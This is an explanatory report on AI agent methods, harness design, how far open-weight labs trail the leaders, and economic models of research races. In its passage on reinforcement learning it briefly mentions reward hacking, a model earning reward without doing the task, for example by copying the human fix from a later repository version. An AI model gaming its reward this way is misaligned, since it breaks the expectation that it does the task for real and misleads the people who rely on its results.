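# Large Labs and the Pace of Progress in AI Agent Methods

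## What an agent method is, and what it means for one to be surpassed

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting, observing the result and acting again. Most agents now in use are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that takes in text and produces text in reply. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent built on the same model can look through a company's code for a fault, repair it, run the tests and report back, without anyone typing between the steps. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two well-known examples.

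A few well-funded companies set most of the new records in work on AI agents, and many other labs compete with them. Whether that competition makes the field move fast, and how soon better methods will replace today's, depend on what counts as a method and what counts as replacing one.

### The model and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. Other software, called the harness, has to run the commands the model proposes, return the results and repeat this loop until the work is done. The harness also gives the model tools and manages its context (the text the model sees at each call). Many researchers call it a scaffold. In their survey of the field, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the harness. They divide H into six jobs: turning raw signals such as terminal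 output into something the model can use, filling the context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking or restraining what happens.

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) sets a stricter test, with four requirements, and shows what goes wrong without each. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools it cannot work on the code, and without context management old output builds up until the model loses track of the task. The last requirement is some control that does not depend on the model following instructions, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a success the agent reports actually happened. An agent's harness operates while the work is going on, unlike the software for grading finished work that programmers also call a "harness".

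### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a user complains that a program crashes whenever it opens an empty file, and hands the complaint to a coding agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the loop that OpenAI's Codex runs. The repair would go through it roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's complaint.
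2. The model takes in the prompt and produces either a final message or a request for a tool. Here it requests a search for the function that opens files.
3. The harness runs the search and appends the output to the prompt. The model receives the whole prompt again, now a little longer, and asks to see the file.
4. The file's contents reveal the fault. The model requests an edit, and the harness changes the file on disk.
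5. The model requests a test run. One test fails, the error text goes into the prompt, and the model proposes a second edit. This time the tests pass.
6. The model produces a message with no tool request in it. The loop ends and control returns to the user.

Codex sends the full conversation with every call to the model, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle in one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can reach that limit. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

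### Where a method can live

An agent method is any technique that makes agents work better. Some methods are part of the harness, such as a better prompt, a new tool, a memory file, a checking step, or several agents working together. A developer can add one of these without changing the model.

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a good example, a harness that builds whole applications with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would and sends back a list of faults. The engineer asked both this harness and a single agent for a tool for making retro video games. The single agent's version looked reasonable, but its game did not respond to any input. The harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison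 is more a demonstration than a measurement, because it used one request and one run of each system, and the harness's builder judged the results.

Other methods are part of training, and the most important is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give the typical coding case: a repository with a failing test suite, a request to fix the bug, and a grader that runs the tests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes one such set-up, with 16 problems in each training batch and 64 attempts at each problem. The attempts are repeated because the common algorithms learn by comparing attempts at the same problem, so they learn nothing from a problem if all 64 attempts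 fail or all 64 pass. The grader also has to be hard to fool. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task, for instance by finding the human fix in a later version of the repository.

Harness design and model training can overlap. Cursor, a coding-tool company, trained its Composer 2 model inside the same harness that its customers use, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) goes further and revises the harness's tools during reinforcement learning. A model trained in these ways may owe part of its skill to one particular harness.

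### Beaten, absorbed or kept

A method counts as surpassed when another does the same work better at similar cost, or when newer models can do the work just as well without it. Some methods are never surpassed in either way.

A rival can surpass a method by doing the same job better. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 mobile-software tasks in the open-source harness OpenCode and 12% in Cursor's. Since the model was the same, the harness is the natural explanation for the difference. But those percentages mean one success against six, which is thin evidence for a sixfold gap, and a total score cannot show which part of Cursor's harness helped. Showing that one method beats another requires a fixed model, enough tasks and a count of the costs.

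**Absorbed into the model.** A newer model can make part of a harness unnecessary, without a rival harness replacing it. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work too early as it neared what it treated as its context limit. They responded with context resets, which clear the context and start a fresh agent with a written handover. The next model they used, Claude Opus 4.5, largely stopped finishing early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight". With Opus 4.6, the engineer behind the three-agent harness also dropped its "sprints", which had made the generator build one feature at a time. Anthropic may have trained against these weaknesses, or the better models may simply have lacked them.

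Cursor's report describes a deliberate move of a method into training. A harness can ask a model for a summary when the context fills up. Cursor made these summaries part of reinforcement learning, giving them more reward when the task succeeded and less when they had left out something vital. The trained summaries led to fewer errors than separately prompted ones and used far fewer tokens. The model learned to choose what to keep, though the harness still has to restart it from the summary. Similarly, a harness can hand a decision over to the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Opus 4.6 filter the output of its own tools raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 45.3% to 61.6%.

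*SkillScaffold* (2026) tests absorption more directly. During training, the model received written hints, mainly on tasks it always failed without them. The researchers later retested it without hints on tasks where hints had helped early on. Success rose by 16.6 to 65.0 percentage points across four benchmarks, though on one the margin of error extended to zero. Further practice on the same tasks would have raised the scores somewhat anyway, so the hints don't account for the whole rise.

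A model cannot always learn to do alone what it can do inside a harness. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, put a small model inside a search harness, recorded its runs, and trained a second model of the same size to reproduce them alone. On bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle, the second model never matched the first, however much data or training it got. Larger models did, and eventually outperformed the original with its harness. The pattern held on competition mathematics. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 43.6% in a harness that made 85 calls per problem, but the same model, trained on the transcripts and working alone, levelled off near 36%. Moving to a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap.

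Their explanation comes from complexity theory. A problem can be treated as a map, where each call to the model answers only whether a road connects two given towns. The harness combines the answers to find out whether any route leads from start to finish. Answering the route question in one pass is computationally harder. If a widely believed conjecture holds (that the complexity class NL is not contained in the class TC⁰), no network of fixed depth and reasonable size can do it for every map, even with brief written reasoning. Longer reasoning helps, as Gai and colleagues found on arithmetic problems. The models tested were small and trained by imitation, and reinforcement learning might do better. Still, the result is a reason to expect more absorption when a new, larger model arrives than while the model stays the same size.

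The basic loop is the clearest example of a method that has stayed in standard use. Epoch AI tests models on coding tasks with a simple loop and a few tools for running commands and editing files. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that those tools have lasted, with minor changes, through several generations of coding models. Companies rewrite their own loops, and Anthropic now runs a service in which the harness is a replaceable part behind fixed interfaces, but these changes replace one version of the loop with another. To surpass the loop itself, someone would have to build agents that work without it, and making a model stronger does not by itself do that.

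A stronger model can make a method unnecessary for some tasks but not for others. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator in Anthropic's three-agent harness was no longer needed on tasks the generator could handle alone, but it still helped on harder ones. When the agents built a music program, for example, the evaluator found that the record button captured no sound. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found the same tendency when strong models wrote harnesses for weaker ones. As the model inside the harness got stronger, there was less to correct and a greater risk of spoiling answers that were already right.

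### Three measures of progress

Task benchmarks are fixed sets of problems with a score. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped to create, has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent sees a description of each issue, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its material in training, and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI, frontier models' scores on SWE-bench Pro also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

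An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates it from success rates on more than a hundred software tasks and puts GPT-5's at about 2 hours 17 minutes. The figure indicates how hard a task the agent can manage and does not measure how long the agent works.

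The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale of model ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits them jointly so that a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), or 50% when C equals D. Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 sets the scale. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index came out.

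### Two claims that do not follow automatically

Two claims can be false even though they sound obvious. The first is that having many labs work on agents makes the field progress quickly, and the second is that fast progress makes today's methods short-lived.

Ten labs that solve the same problem in secret do ten times the work for one advance. The market for training tasks shows signs of this duplication. Barber and Denain report that labs are building more of their tasks in-house, partly to keep their priorities confidential. Two founders of firms that sell such tasks told them that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. A lab that wants what a rival has bought exclusively must pay for its own version. The premium shows that labs value secrecy, but not how much of their work overlaps.

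Models can improve a great deal while the agent's loop stays the same, so rapid model progress need not make methods short-lived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Those measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy. Such gains come through training and can leave the loop and its basic tools unchanged. The harness still matters, though. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly.

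### Why the lifespan of a method matters

Safety tests and rules written for today's agents may fit their successors badly. Anthropic's engineers moved access tokens, the digital keys an agent uses to connect to other services, out of reach of the agent's code. They chose this over limiting what each key can open, because a limit assumes the model will find nothing harmful to do with the key, and that assumption weakens as models improve. OpenAI tracks autonomous coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, but the standard test of that ability stopped working for the most advanced models within about 18 months. METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable time horizons above 16 hours. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* points out that much of an agent's exposure to attack lies in its harness. A model that passes a safety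 test in one harness may therefore have weaknesses that appear only when a customer puts it in another.

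## Who does the work, and how far behind the others are

Companies now make nearly all of the AI models that specialists consider important. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models for 2025. Companies made 87 of them alone and five with universities, and a university made one alone.

### Concentrated and crowded

OpenAI released 19 of the 95 models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Those three account for 42, or about 44%. With Anthropic (seven) and Elon Musk's xAI (five), the share rises to 57%.

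Yet at least 15 other organisations also appear on the list, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax in China, LG in South Korea and several universities. None of them made more than four models. Two of the year's models picked at random come from the same organisation about one time in ten, as often as they would if ten organisations had shared the work equally. An industry can be this concentrated and still have many competitors because building one good model costs far less than repeatedly building leading ones.

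Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list is incomplete. A list that favours record scores will also favour whoever can afford the largest training runs. The number of releases is also a poor guide to who leads. Anthropic made fewer notable models than Alibaba in 2025, but its Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at 174. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

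The larger problem is that the list counts models, not agent methods. A new way of managing context or a better checking step gets no entry, however many agents use it. Research papers would be a more natural place to look for methods. The United States made 50 notable models in 2025 to China's 30, but China leads in publications and citations, and it accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Those figures cover all of AI, and even a count of agent papers by employer would miss whatever companies choose not to publish.

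Companies keep much of their work on models private. Of the 95 models, 80 were released without their training code and only four with code that anyone may use freely. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Stanford HAI also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. The most common form of release in 2025 was through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the company's computers but not download it. This was how 45 models were released.

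For agents, this hides reinforcement learning, the more valuable half of the work. A customer can often work out what a harness does by watching it, but not how the model was trained. Still, the figure of 80 overstates the secrecy, because a company can explain a method without publishing its code, as Cursor did when it described how it trained Composer 2 to write its own summaries.

### Computing power, money and staff

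Training runs and experiments need computing power, and a few companies have far more of it than the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates combine research, training and serving customers, and are in units of the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

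| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. OpenAI's figure is the most certain of the large ones because the company has disclosed how much power its data centres draw. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years. In 2025, only about half of that capacity went to research and training, and the rest served users.

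The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion that most AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier models. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the computing power they use from companies like these. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud providers.

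Differences in spending are just as wide. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000. Even after allowing for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high. Pay is only a rough sign of where the talent is, but the United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country. However, the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

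With gaps of this size, one might expect the smaller labs to be years behind.

### How to measure a lag

A lag is the time between the leading model reaching a level of ability and a follower reaching it. Most estimates compare closed models, which their makers keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high, and counts the days between the two models.

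Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows until a better open-weight model appears, measuring it on a release day gives its smallest value. Raschka's list of release-day lags includes 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, now the best American open-weight model.

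Epoch AI averaged the gap between open-weight models and the leading model over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, so the result does not depend on the choice of a single day. For each day, it took the best open-weight model on the ECI and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

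The estimated lag depends on how "significantly better" is defined. ECI scores have margins of error, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leading model if the open-weight model scored higher in as few as 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose to six months.

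In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the gap at three months and about 7 points. The later estimate is a month longer, but that doesn't show that the followers fell further behind over the winter, because the earlier estimate averaged almost three years, from January 2023 on, and the later one less than five months. The lag on any given day also depends on who released a model most recently. By 1 September 2026, the ECI gap had shrunk to 5 points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

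Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also fitted trends to METR's measurements of task length and found open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. By that fit, a closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as an open-weight one. By the rule of thumb that 5 ECI points double the time horizon, however, an 8-point gap would mean tasks three times as long. The two estimates of time agree better than the two estimates of ability, so quoting these lags in months is safer than converting them into hours of work.

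All of these figures are backward-looking. A four-month lag means that today's best open-weight models match the closed models of four months ago. They may take more or less than four months to match today's closed models, depending on how large the latest jump was.

### Why public and private tests disagree

Followers look closer to the leaders on public benchmarks than on private ones. An analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026, using a different procedure from Epoch AI's, set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions the developers cannot download.

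The most likely reason is that smaller labs aim more of their training at the public tests. They may fail to filter the test questions out of their training data, or build practice tasks that closely resemble those questions. Epoch AI suspects for the same reason that its own four-month figure is too low.

But some of the difference may come from the testing itself. To keep their questions secret, people who run private benchmarks often test Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and the hosted copies sometimes perform a little worse. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics benchmarks, which may have raised the closed models' scores. And the private benchmarks test a different mix of skills, since they include all three that the analysis classed as reasoning. For an agent that has to work on a company's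 own code, the private figure is probably the better guide, because that code is not on any public test either.

Security testing gives some of the best evidence on agents, because attacking a network takes many steps that depend on earlier ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares models on short tasks and on long simulated attacks. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On one long attack, a 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

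AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and cannot tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked a particular hacking skill or been unable to keep a long plan going. If the problem was planning, followers are further behind on agent work than their scores on short tasks suggest.

The same institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in this field had narrowed. However, GLM-5.2 had caught up only with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in AISI's records. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Its successor, GLM-5.3, was still six to seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026, according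 to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, are more optimistic about the followers. They write for SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm. They divide the history of language models into three eras and compare models on tests typical of each. In the reasoning era, an open-weight model took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model. In the current agent era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in six months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era.

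That is a bold trend to draw from three eras, and six months is more than half of 8.5. The starting points also depend on the choice of tests. Cloutier and colleagues, like Raschka, report how long DeepSeek took to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 had matched it by its release in January 2025, after 130 days. On the SemiAnalysis tests, DeepSeek did not match it until an updated R1 in May. The lag is therefore four months by one measure and more than eight by the other.

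### The lead among the largest labs

The leading companies overtake each other much faster than open-weight models catch up with them. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model has led for as long since. OpenAI's o1 came closest, at just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

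Seven weeks is also about how often the leaders release a model. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released one every 51 days on average in the agent era, down from every 120 days in the era before. When companies release small improvements often, a model can lose first place without its maker having fallen far behind, and the model that replaces it may come from the same company.

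Some differences near the top are also too small to show for certain which model is ahead. Under Epoch AI's newest method for calculating the index, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The rapid turnover does show that several companies can reach roughly the same level at about the same time, which was not true in 2023.

### How methods spread

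If followers with a tenth of the computing power are only months behind, they must be either learning some things from the leaders or discovering them independently. Epoch AI examined the main routes and asked whether each helps smaller labs more than larger ones, since a technique that both can use doesn't change the gap between them.

Even a vague public description of a method can help other labs a great deal. When Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, outsiders learned the general design but not the details. Within seven months, a small academic team built its own version, which scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and needed roughly half the computing power to train. Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Several labs had their own within months of OpenAI showing that they worked. According to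 hearsay, Anthropic had one within about two weeks of the announcement of o1. Once a lab knows that something can be done, it can assign people to it without fearing that the effort is hopeless.

When a lab releases a model's weights, followers can download the finished model and build on it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), observed that some Chinese companies began building their own foundation models only after DeepSeek's success. Many needed only about six months to come near the best open-weight models. They had DeepSeek's papers as well as its weights, so it is hard to say which helped more. The large labs can use both too, and anyone may adopt GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek devised. Open publication therefore keeps the field closer together without favouring the followers much.

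Training on a rival's outputs is the route with the best evidence of a lopsided benefit. In this practice, usually called distillation, a lab sends a leading model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI estimates could have yielded 100 billion tokens (the pieces of words that models process). By comparison, DeepSeek had used about 4 billion tokens to pass much of R1's skill to smaller models.

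How much skill distillation transfers depends on the size of the model being trained. R1 solved 79.8% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. From this and a few other cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut a lab's computing costs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation works best on narrow skills. A lab that wants a good agent will still have to build training tasks and do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, because copying another model's answers is a poor substitute for trial and error.

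Researchers who change labs carry know-how with them, including what their old lab tried and abandoned, which no paper records. Some have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, but researchers also move the other way, and the largest labs can pay the most. One economic study that Epoch AI cites found that when other firms in the same line of technology increase their research by 10%, a company's own market value rises by 2 to 3%. This is a rough indication of what all borrowing between firms is worth, including through hiring, and it is small next to a tenfold gap in computing power.

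**Imitation of visible products.** Anyone who pays for a coding agent can watch which tools it picks, when it makes a plan and how it recovers from a failed test. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes. But their account of coding agents shows that watching is not enough. Anthropic put Claude Code on general release in May 2025. Cloutier and colleagues write that OpenAI's Codex was still crude by comparison around the end of that year, even though its model scored higher on their tests. OpenAI had plenty of skilled staff and could study Claude Code closely. It was also busy with other products, such as web browsers, and this may explain the lag better than any secret Anthropic kept.

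The code for the Claude Code harness leaked in March 2026. A leak like that reveals the prompts, tools and loop, but not the model, and a harness may work less well with a model that wasn't trained in it. Rivals could already read open-source harnesses such as OpenCode, so the leak probably saved them only some guesswork.

However a follower learns about a new method, it needs time to use it. Epoch AI points out that a lab that understood a method on the day of its release might still need three months for a training run. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would not need to do if copying were easy.

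Changes to a harness can spread faster than changes to a model because they need no training run. A lag on the ECI or a public benchmark mostly reflects the models, so it may be a poor guide to how long a new tool or checking step stays exclusive.

### Do followers need leaders?

A short lag might mean that leadership matters little, because if one lab stopped work, another would arrive at the same place a few months later. The rapid changes at the top of the ECI and some of the history of reasoning models support this. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major lab was publishing research by the middle of 2024 on letting models use more computation for each answer. OpenAI released the first product based on this idea, o1-preview, that September.

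The other possibility is that followers are close behind because they have someone to follow. Epoch AI notes that modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with size, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI worked mainly on making its models cheaper and faster. The frontier hardly rose, and open-weight models caught up. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 on the SemiAnalysis tests for that era, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o. But by then OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models, and the gap had opened again. The followers had reached the old frontier but were not the first to pass it. They had very little time to try, so the episode can't settle whether they would have.

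OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. A lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would therefore be about 20 months behind if it used the methods the leader used when it had that much computing power. The measured lags are two to ten months, so the followers must be getting more out of each chip than the leader did when its models were at the same level.

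Comparing individual models supports the same conclusion. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the ECI in January 2026, within the margin of error of GPT-5's 150 from the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing power to train as GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Neither calculation can separate what Moonshot invented from what it borrowed.

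Which of the largest labs leads seems to matter much less than whether the leader has very large resources. The leading companies can overtake one another within weeks. Smaller labs can reproduce their results at much lower cost, but much of that saving appears to come from knowing what works and from training on the leaders' outputs. Counting every lab within a few months of the frontier as an independent source of new methods would therefore overstate the number of such sources.

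The companies may soon provide a better test of whether their rivals depend on them, by keeping their strongest models from the public or selling them only to selected customers. Rivals would then have fewer outputs to train on and no product to study. Those that depend on the leaders should fall further behind, while those with good ideas of their own should not. Outsiders could not measure the gap properly, however, because they can compare only the models they can test. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after training finished. Every comparison published in those seven months would have missed the best model in the field.

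## What economic theory says about many rivals

Economists have modelled research races for decades but still disagree about whether more competitors make an industry more inventive. Most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions, which a very simple model of a race makes clear.

### The simplest race

Suppose n labs are looking for a better agent method, such as a way to keep an agent on course through a week-long task. Each lab finds one at a rate of h per year, independently of the others and regardless of what it has tried before. The labs' rates add up, so the expected wait until the first success is 1/(nh). If h is 0.5, the average wait is two years with one lab and 1/(8 × 0.5) = 0.25 years, or three months, for the first success among eight labs.

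Eight real labs would try many of the same things. To allow for this, let effective effort grow as n^b, with b below 1. If b is 0.5, eight labs do the work of about 2.8 independent ones, and the wait is about eight and a half months. Eight labs that each picked one of eight research directions at random would still cover more than five of them on average, so a drop to 2.8 suggests that labs follow one another or the same fashions.

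### Dividing a fixed stock of computing power

In the calculation so far, every new lab has as many chips as the first. In the short run, though, a new lab's chips come largely out of someone else's supply. Suppose a single lab with all the computing power finds a method at rate h, and a lab with a share s of that power finds one at rate h × s^a. If n labs divide the stock equally, their total rate is n × h × (1/n)^a = h × n^(1−a). Splitting the stock speeds up discovery when a is below 1 and slows it down when a is above 1. If the labs also duplicate each other's work, the total becomes h × n^(b−a), so splitting helps only if b is larger than a.

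The table gives the expected wait for eight labs when one lab with the whole stock would take 24 months.

| Value of a | No duplication (b = 1) | Square-root duplication (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (computing power makes no difference) | 3 months | 8.5 months |
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 24 months | 68 months |
| 1.2 | 36 months | 103 months |

Depending on two numbers that nobody has measured well, eight labs could be eight times as fast as one or four times as slow.

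Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes an exponent of 0.5, so a lab needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers some indirect evidence by estimating how well researchers' work can substitute for computing power in frontier AI research. In its main model the two substitute easily for each other, but in a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they hardly do. If the second model is right, a lab with few chips can't make up for the shortage with clever staff, and the exponent is probably close to 1. It could even exceed 1 for experiments that are informative only at full scale.

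The exponent is probably lower for harness methods, which need no training run, than for training methods. Spreading chips over many labs should therefore harm research on harnesses less than research on training.

Dividing computing power unequally among labs makes little difference to their combined speed. If a lab's speed rises with the square root of its computing power (an exponent of 0.5), Epoch AI's estimates for five leading American developers imply that the five together would be about 2.2 times as fast as one lab with all their chips. Five equal labs would be only slightly faster.

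### Whether rivals make each lab try harder

A lab can also change its own effort when rivals appear. In the classic model, from Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays a sum x at the start, which buys it a success rate h(x). The first to succeed wins a prize worth V. If R is the combined rate of the firm's rivals and r is the discount rate, the firm's expected profit is

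V × h(x) / (R + h(x) + r) − x.

Rivals make it less likely that a firm's investment will earn anything. Once at least two firms are racing, each further entrant leads every firm to invest less. The first discovery still comes sooner, because the extra firm adds more than the others cut.

Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption and published the result under the same main title. In their version a firm pays x continuously until somebody wins, plus a fixed cost F for entering, so its expected profit is

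(V × h(x) − x) / (R + h(x) + r) − F.

Each added rival now reduces a firm's chance of winning but also shortens how long the firm has to pay. Each firm then spends more as rivals join, which is the opposite of Loury's result, and the first discovery again comes sooner.

AI labs fit both descriptions. A lab that has signed a contract for several years of computing power has paid in advance, as in Loury's model. But it can move that computing power to another project as soon as a rival announces the method the lab was looking for, so its spending on any single method is closer to Lee and Wilde's model.

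Faster discovery may still be wasteful. In Loury's model, each firm invests more than would be best for all the firms together, because it ignores how its success hurts the others' chances. Free entry can also bring in too many firms.

In both models, only the winner can use the discovery. Gilbert (2006) surveyed the theory in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and found that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when inventors have exclusive rights, and generally weakens it when they don't, because several firms share the gains. There are exceptions in both cases, and Gilbert concludes that no theoretical prediction holds across all market and technological conditions. Agent methods are closer to the case without exclusive rights, because open-weight labs match the leaders' results within months and anyone can study a harness by using it.

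In the simple race, past research also does not improve a firm's chances. Gilbert describes other models in which a firm succeeds once it has done enough research. In those models, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader can ignore it. When discovery is uncertain, a follower has more reason to continue, and in some simulations the leader eases off and relies on what it knows while the follower spends more to catch up. AI labs that trail by months have mostly kept racing. Uncertainty may explain this, but so may cheap imitation, which Gilbert's survey does not cover.

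### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to reconcile these results. They followed 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an upside-down U. The peak lay near the middle of the data, where profits after the cost of capital averaged about 5% of sales.

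Innovation can itself change the level of competition, so Aghion and colleagues used policy changes that had little obvious connection with innovation, such as privatisations and the European single market. They still found a curve of the same shape.

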